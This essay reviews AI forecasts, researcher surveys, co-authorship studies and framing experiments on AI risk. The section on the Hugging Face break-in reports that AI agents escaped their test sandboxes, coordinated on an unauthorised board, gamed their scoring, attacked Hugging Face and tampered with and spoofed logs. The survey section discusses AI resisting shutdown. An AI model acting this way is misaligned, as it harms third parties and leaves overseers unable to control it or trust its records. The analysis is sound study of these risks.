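
Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a better record on capability. His opponents Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the technical predictions in his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" were "eerily accurate". They also wrote that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Their praise is useful evidence because they are his opponents, but with so many people making forecasts, a few will do well by luck.

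In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his critics made a joint prediction that proved too cautious. In an essay in Asterisk, they thought AI might match expert humans by 2027 or 2028 on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

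That score depended on the test setup. The 99.9% came from software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, the same model scored 62.7%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% and 70.3% with the same two setups in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI had already defended the more generous setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that agents do best when they remember what they have done. This is reasonable, since a person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. But a customer who runs the model some other way may get a score closer to the lower figure.

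The joint authors had called this result "possible" and gave no probability, so its early arrival doesn't make them wrong.

### Discoveries that nobody expected before 2029

The joint essay's firmer forecast, that AI still wouldn't be discovering new science on its own in early 2029, was wrong within about a year. The clearest counterexample is the theorem VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic released an AI-written proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day.

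The theorem concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent is the sum, over every way of choosing one number from each row with no two in the same column, of the product of the chosen numbers. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 quintillion such products, yet a shortcut computes its determinant in a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

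A shortcut here takes at most about n^k steps for an n-by-n table, for some fixed k. Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is a positive constant. With logarithms to base 2, n^k equals 2^(k log n). As n grows, c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for any fixed k, so Valiant was right. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the field's most important result of the year, at least for now.

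People chose the problem and staff helped with the presentation, but Anthropic's model found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. This proof is therefore a better test of the forecast than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude produced the same month with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

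Models that anyone can buy can also make discoveries independently. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes how Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues used one, GPT-6.2 Astra, to work on a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

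The joint essay made no exception for mathematics when it referred to "new science", and the "AI 2027" team signed that sentence too. A defender could argue that mathematics isn't science, because a proof needs none of the real-world trials that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the bottleneck. A narrower forecast about laboratory science may well hold until 2029. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also moved their median dates for strong AGI later, by two, four and two years respectively. The proofs of 2026 suggest that they were revising in the wrong direction.

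Experts outside the camps were surprised too. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admitted he hadn't imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

The successes are a selected sample, however. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but that it had solved under 10% of the problems it tried. That implies it tried more than 3,700 problems.

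### Reliability and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be gradual even if AI is capable, partly because a system that usually works still can't run anything important on its own.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives them some support. The Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%.

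If a model made mistakes at random 3% of the time, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception tasks. Clustered errors are easier to manage than random ones because a company can learn where they occur and have people keep doing those tasks.

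Kelly and colleagues also favoured people by keeping only questions that some model had failed and at least three of four human testers had solved. Even so, the testers were right only 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. Each tester answered a question once, so nobody knows how consistent people would be over 16 answers. The results show that AI is less dependable than its scores on hard tests suggest, but not that it is less dependable than a person.

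Longer, vaguer tasks may give the sceptics better evidence. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, accepted that it was probably a genuine advance (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and better results where a computer can verify the answer. Two months later Mowshowitz, who worries far more than Marcus about losing control of AI, wrote that the next version could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what its user wanted. Marcus's prediction has held up so far, although Mowshowitz was relying on his own impressions and those of other users.

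Adoption is harder to score because the two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them until GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically. The AI Futures Project points to how many doctors already consult ChatGPT. These findings are compatible, since a doctor can try a chatbot in a minute but a hospital may need years to reorganise around one. Counting users therefore can't test the normal-technology view. A better measure would be how many organisations have changed who does which job and who is responsible for mistakes.

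In the months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors without people. That claim now looks overconfident, because the employees of frontier companies who signed the July 2026 letter thought the opposite. The employees may be mistaken, and automated research could still run into outside bottlenecks.

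### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. But about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

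The testing organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents apparently carried out the attack to learn how the scoring worked. Seven percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records did not reliably show what they had done.

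The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to accept redactions. According to METR's text, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where they noted it. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across the major AI companies.

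This fits the safety camp's long-standing warning that a system trained to score well will pursue the score in ways its makers never intended. It counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that keeping AI under control without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", because separate sandboxes are that sort of control. They could answer that OpenAI built its sandboxes badly and better ones would have worked. That may be true, but OpenAI has more money and expertise than most organisations that will run such agents.

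The incident doesn't prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about alignment itself. In the joint essay, they and the "AI 2027" team both predicted that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect.

The break-in gives much less support to predictions of human extinction. OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises, and the agents were looking for information about a test. Nothing in the investigators' summary suggests a plan to harm people or to take lasting control of anything. The break-in also doesn't settle the best crux from the eight-week study, which was about models that copy themselves and evade shutdown.

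How much the incident should change a person's forecast depends on what they expected beforehand. If they think such a break-in is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, their odds of catastrophe should double. The concerned group's closing forecast of 20% would rise to 33%, and the sceptics' 0.12% would rise to 0.24%. Anyone who thought such incidents equally likely in both worlds shouldn't change their forecast. The two groups could therefore agree on every detail of what happened in July and still have very different forecasts.

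### Present harms and promised benefits

Ethics writers mostly describe harm that has already happened, such as the arrest of a Palestinian man over a mistranslated greeting. These reports don't need to be checked against later events, because they were already true when published.

The near-term warning that people would use AI to manipulate elections spread far beyond the ethics camp. In the second half of 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor counted this among the widely predicted risks that had not materialized. The prediction looks wrong so far, though a small effect on voters would be hard to detect. They also say that two other harms took most observers by surprise, the spread of AI companions and "AI psychosis", a label for delusions in people whose chatbots flatter and agree with them. Counting only the harms that people predicted would therefore underestimate the harm AI has done.

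Many readers took *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to imply that language models couldn't produce original reasoning, though the paper gave no date by which the models' indifference to meaning would limit them. A language model has since proved VP ≠ VNP, so that implication was wrong. A philosopher can still maintain that the model understood nothing, but then a lack of understanding is no longer a reason to expect weak performance.

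Accelerationists were right about the direction of capability. Marc Andreessen predicted an "intelligence takeoff" in October 2023, and the past year looks more like one than most forecasters expected. He deserves some credit, but the safety camp expected the same thing. His distinctive promise was that AI would save lives, and a proof in complexity theory doesn't fulfil it. He gave no date or number, so nobody can say whether medicine is progressing as fast as he predicted. His assurance that machines work for people and always will is easier to check, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are a counterexample because they were not working for anyone.

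### What is left of the hype charge

A claim can start as hype and later come true. Critics had good reason to call the pause letter's evidence thin, since much of it came from the industry. But those who also assumed that the claimed abilities were imaginary or decades away have turned out to be wrong, at least in mathematics and on several of the tests meant to expose AI's limits.

The charge still applies to people who treat a high score as proof of something broader. Greg Brockman of OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as AGI, and Marcus replied that success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't establish that, despite the test's name. ARC Prize's own definition of AGI supports him, because it requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of puzzle games can't cover every skill. Marcus also complained that enthusiasts had tried the model before its release while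 sceptics had not, so the first reviews were likely to be favourable.

AI companies' boldest predictions are still unresolved. By November 2025, major companies were saying that they would automate AI research and achieve superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Other unresolved predictions have no deadline. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson wouldn't guess whether a proof would come within days or take more than a year.

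The table lists the open predictions whose outcomes would best test the camps' views against each other, with the earliest date anyone could score each one fairly.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Earliest fair score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025 | End of 2027 |
| Major AI companies | Superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 2022 tournament | Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists (superforecasters 1%, experts 9%) | 2030 |
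| Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Strong AGI, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | 2030 onwards |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests | No date given |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | 2075 |

The prediction in the first row comes due first but will be the hardest to judge. Research mathematics in late 2026 already looks very different from 2025, while many other jobs may not, and Narayanan and Kapoor haven't said how much change would count against their prediction.

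## Surveys and co-authorship data on how views and researchers divide

The record of predictions covers one tournament and a few well-known forecasters. Surveys are a way to learn what thousands of other AI researchers think, but most of those contacted don't reply. The largest surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI began proving famous conjectures, so their percentages describe opinion at that time.

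### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the participants were academics. About a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

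Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

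These clusters group opinions rather than people. Field linked statements whose correlation could be as weak as 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Many participants must therefore hold a mixture of the two views. The average answer was close to the midpoint both on whether AIs will be mere tools (3.06 out of 5) and on whether the risks are overstated (3.13).

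*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey in which Luye Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups. The largest group, about 41%, was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. About 21% were simply positive.

Field's participants agreed most widely that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the results, 78% in the abstract). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to study it, but it means that the 77% can't all be counted as supporters of the safety camp.

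Participants divided almost evenly over whether people should build AGI soon, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Of all participants, 23% wanted it built as fast as possible, 28% soon but not at full speed, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually", while 36% of people in industry chose "as fast as possible", though both groups had fewer than 20 members.

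Some of the answers now look dated. Only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments they reject. The survey covered instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use some of the same means to reach them. A system built to cure malaria and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither can succeed once someone switches it off. A capable enough system might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even though nobody programmed it to do either.

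Only 21% of participants knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which is too low. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think they could always turn off a misbehaving AI (correlation −0.30) and less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

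The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers, and some of it presumably comes from the safety researchers, who may have learned the vocabulary because they were already worried. Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09) with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. 51% of participants expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many people accept something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

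If ignorance of safety terms explains scepticism, a sceptic could equally argue that ignorance of machine learning explains fear. The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts, and people who knew more about one of these, Markov random fields, were more likely to think AGI too distant to worry about.

An experiment would be better evidence, and Field ran a small one. The software randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on rapid progress in the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was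 too small to distinguish from chance.

This doesn't rule out an effect, because only 87 people, about 22 per passage, continued past the reading, and each spent less than five minutes on it. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study hardly changed their views after far more reading and argument.

A much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, also counts against Field's explanation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else. Unfamiliarity is associated with low concern in Field's sample, but there is little sign that it causes low concern.

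### How the question changes the answer

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the AI Impacts survey in 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

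Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some also required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

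The complaint about assumptions doesn't affect the 5% figure, because that question refers only to "future AI advances". But Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were carefully analysing the risk, and this objection is harder to answer. Someone who has never considered extinction still has to enter a number, and 5% is a natural way to write "unlikely". AI Impacts treats the 5% median among people who had barely thought about the subject as evidence that worried activists didn't skew the sample. It is good evidence of that, but it also suggests that many of the answers were guesses.

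Answers to similar questions have varied a good deal. A 2019 survey in the table, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about extinction separately from other bad outcomes.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Extinction, as one possible long-run result of human-level AI | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
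| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk on the risk, before it began | The same as the second row, if AI development is unimpeded | 50% |

The three 2023 versions went to randomly chosen parts of the same sample. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet it got the highest median. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Most of the difference in the last row probably comes from who chose to attend, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists the added word "unimpeded" and the fixed answer ranges as possible reasons.

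Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect in 2023 when they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. AI Impacts replies that the effect has turned up only once, as far as it knows, and that someone who believes the risk is tiny would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of the ranking of answers, from people who see almost no risk to people who see a great deal, but a weaker defence of any particular number.

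In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and received 4,260 usable replies (4.3%). Researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and call the result a corrective to the safety camp's focus on speculative risks.

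The 3.4% is a share of people, while the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so both can be true. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) are separate categories from existential risk. Together the five make up 12%, which would put them ahead of malicious use, though the true share may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Combining the ethics camp's concerns produces a larger total, with bias, privacy, concentrated power, inequality and the pursuit of profit adding up to 19.4%. Bias alone got only 4.5%, hardly more than existential risk, but it would be odd to conclude from this that researchers dismiss bias.

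The concerns in the two largest categories could come from either camp. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, observes that few of the people worried about misuse described a specific case, so one respondent may have been thinking of fake pornography and another of a bioweapon.

Both teams asked questions that suited their interests. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, while O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on present concerns instead of speculating about future ones. Neither survey is dishonest, but a newspaper could use the AI Impacts survey to report that experts fear extinction and the other to report that they don't.

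On other questions, the London team's respondents agreed with different camps. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images, and two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Ethics writers would welcome both results. But 87% thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 government survey, and less than 1% doubted that AI could improve people's lives.

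### Newer surveys of experts and the public

In late 2025, the Delphi study led by Noetel asked experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. If they had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk. Of the participants, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose concentrated power, and 22.1% chose disinformation. Dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. The list mixes the two camps' concerns, and no risk was chosen by much more than a quarter of the panel.

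The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. They gave dangerous capabilities 21.5% and concentrated power 18.0%, but the margins of error overlap so much that the order means little. These figures are much higher than the extinction estimates partly because the threshold for a "catastrophe" was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Participants also rated only the risks they specialised in, and specialists are likely to think their own risk serious.

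In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Field's earlier sample, 49% wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" or never. The questions and samples differ, so the two figures can't show whether opinion has shifted, but neither suggests that caution is confined to a few campaigners.

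Much of the public is also worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. So people who fear the technology often like using it too.

In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That story appeared the week after several researchers gave public warnings. One of them, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The warnings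 may have raised the figure, but a majority was already worried in the 2025 poll.

The public's 53% and the researchers' 5% are not comparable, because "somewhat likely" can mean almost any probability. The two groups' answers are much more alike when they choose from a list of AI's harms. The researchers in the London survey and the British public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention a Pew Research Center survey in which American experts and the public both wanted more regulation, although the experts were more optimistic about AI.

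### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers might hold similar opinions and still work apart. Roytburg and Miller looked for this separation in academic papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025). They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 44.6% had only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. The safety keywords include robustness and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), so many of these "safety" authors may not particularly fear extinction.

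Roytburg and Miller assigned each author to a side based on the keywords of all their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, they then counted the pairs who had written at least one paper together. Both authors were on the same side in 83.1% of these pairs, a measure network researchers call homophily. The reported figures imply that this share would have been about 51% if people had chosen their co-authors without regard to topic.

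Part of the difference between 51% and 83.1% arises because researchers are labelled by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors always share at least one paper. Their labels will therefore tend to match even when they come from different fields. For example, suppose a fairness researcher and a robustness researcher, with one earlier paper each, write a paper together about jailbreaking. The new paper gives the fairness researcher some safety keywords, and both may then count as safety researchers.

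Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be quite right. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, so someone with only safety keywords can't have a tie to someone with only ethics keywords. Every tie across the divide must involve someone who has used both kinds.

Among authors with two or more papers, 51% count as mixed, 27% as purely safety and 22% as purely ethics. Even one ethics keyword among many safety keywords makes an author mixed. Still, half of these authors have done some work that touches on the other side's subjects, which is hard to reconcile with the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

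They also measured how many steps separate two authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben has written with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, so there is some distance between the groups. But two ethics authors are slightly less likely to be that close, at 15.0% of pairs. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and same-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

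Roytburg and Miller warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most academic networks depend on a few prolific authors, so losing them would cut off any two groups of researchers from each other. The data fit a moderate tendency for the two fields to work apart better than a split between them.

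The safety community's history explains some of that tendency. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors described how the community grew through its own web forums, career advice, forecasting projects, research and prize competitions. A student who entered the field that way would have met future co-authors there and might never have attended a conference on fairness. Their account covers the period up to the early 2020s, but by 2025 Roytburg and Miller could find nearly as many safety papers as ethics papers at established academic conferences.

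### Where the accelerationists are missing

Researchers have seldom studied accelerationists with surveys or co-authorship data. Accelerationism isn't a research field, so a study of conference papers can't identify its supporters by keyword. Many of its best-known supporters are investors, company founders or anonymous account holders, and surveys of published scientists will miss most of them. The closest thing to a count is the 23% in Field's survey who want AGI as fast as possible, but that is only about 20 people, and someone can want AGI soon without opposing regulation.

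In the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it, and 51% of researchers agreed. Those who agreed were much more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of people who rejected the idea. Hype was the main worry for 2% and 10%, respectively.

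Among the survey's respondents, as in the safety and accelerationist camps' own writings, belief that AGI is coming goes with both more enthusiasm and more fear, so it doesn't determine which side a researcher takes. Some respondents may want AGI quickly even though they think it could be catastrophic, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how many.

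## Experiments on how the framing of AI risk changes public concern

If the distraction argument is right, people who have just read warnings about extinction should care less about discrimination or lost jobs than similar people who haven't. Surveys can't easily show whether one worry weakens another, but researchers can test this by randomly assigning what people read. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the reading.

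### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, run in 2024 with hypotheses registered in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

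One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these probabilities upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many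 tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
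| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most ratings of present harms also rose, but only the increase in the first experiment remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

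One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, narrowly missing the adjusted threshold for significance. The drop didn't recur in the third experiment, where the reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The earlier drop may have been chance. It may also have depended on the British half of the sample, or on participants rating only one statement of each kind, whereas those in the third experiment rated them all.

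In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In a University of Zurich press release about the work, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that people are "much more worried" about present risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the findings but objects that the ratings show only that people consider catastrophe less likely. The objection is fair, because none of the three ratings measures worry directly, and a person can worry a lot about something unlikely if it would be bad enough.

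The post's claim that extinction warnings clearly raise concern about present harms is also too strong, because only one of the three experiments supports it after the adjustment. A safer conclusion is that the headlines had little or no effect on how people saw present harms.

### What one set of headlines can't test

These results are strong evidence against the idea that readers have a limited amount of concern and that news about extinction leaves less of it for other AI risks. Arvind Narayanan, who had complained in 2023 that the call for a pause was a distraction, responded to the paper by writing that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes the effect on individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He doubts that those coalitions have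 been distracted either, but different evidence is needed to establish that.

A participant can rate both bias and extinction at 8 out of 10, because rating one risk highly doesn't require rating the other lower. Editors, funders and legislators often have to drop one issue to take up another, and the experiments didn't test that choice. Participants also answered right after reading one set of headlines, while the public has been reading about AI for years. Hoes was right to say only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems, as she put it in the press release.

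Talk of present harms might also reduce concern about extinction, as some people in the safety camp suspect. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that the paper doesn't show whether this happens. The design could answer the question, since one group read only about present harms, but in their main results Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

### Jobs, children and extinction

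Campaigners want to know what to say to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

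Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. A single weak message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which shows how much the results depend on the wording of a few sentences.

All four authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have an interest in finding a strategy that works. But they also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. This makes their finding that such warnings don't persuade everyone else more believable than if it came from critics of the safety camp. They plan to mobilise people around everyday concerns and use the resulting political pressure to reduce AI's risks generally, including the catastrophic ones.

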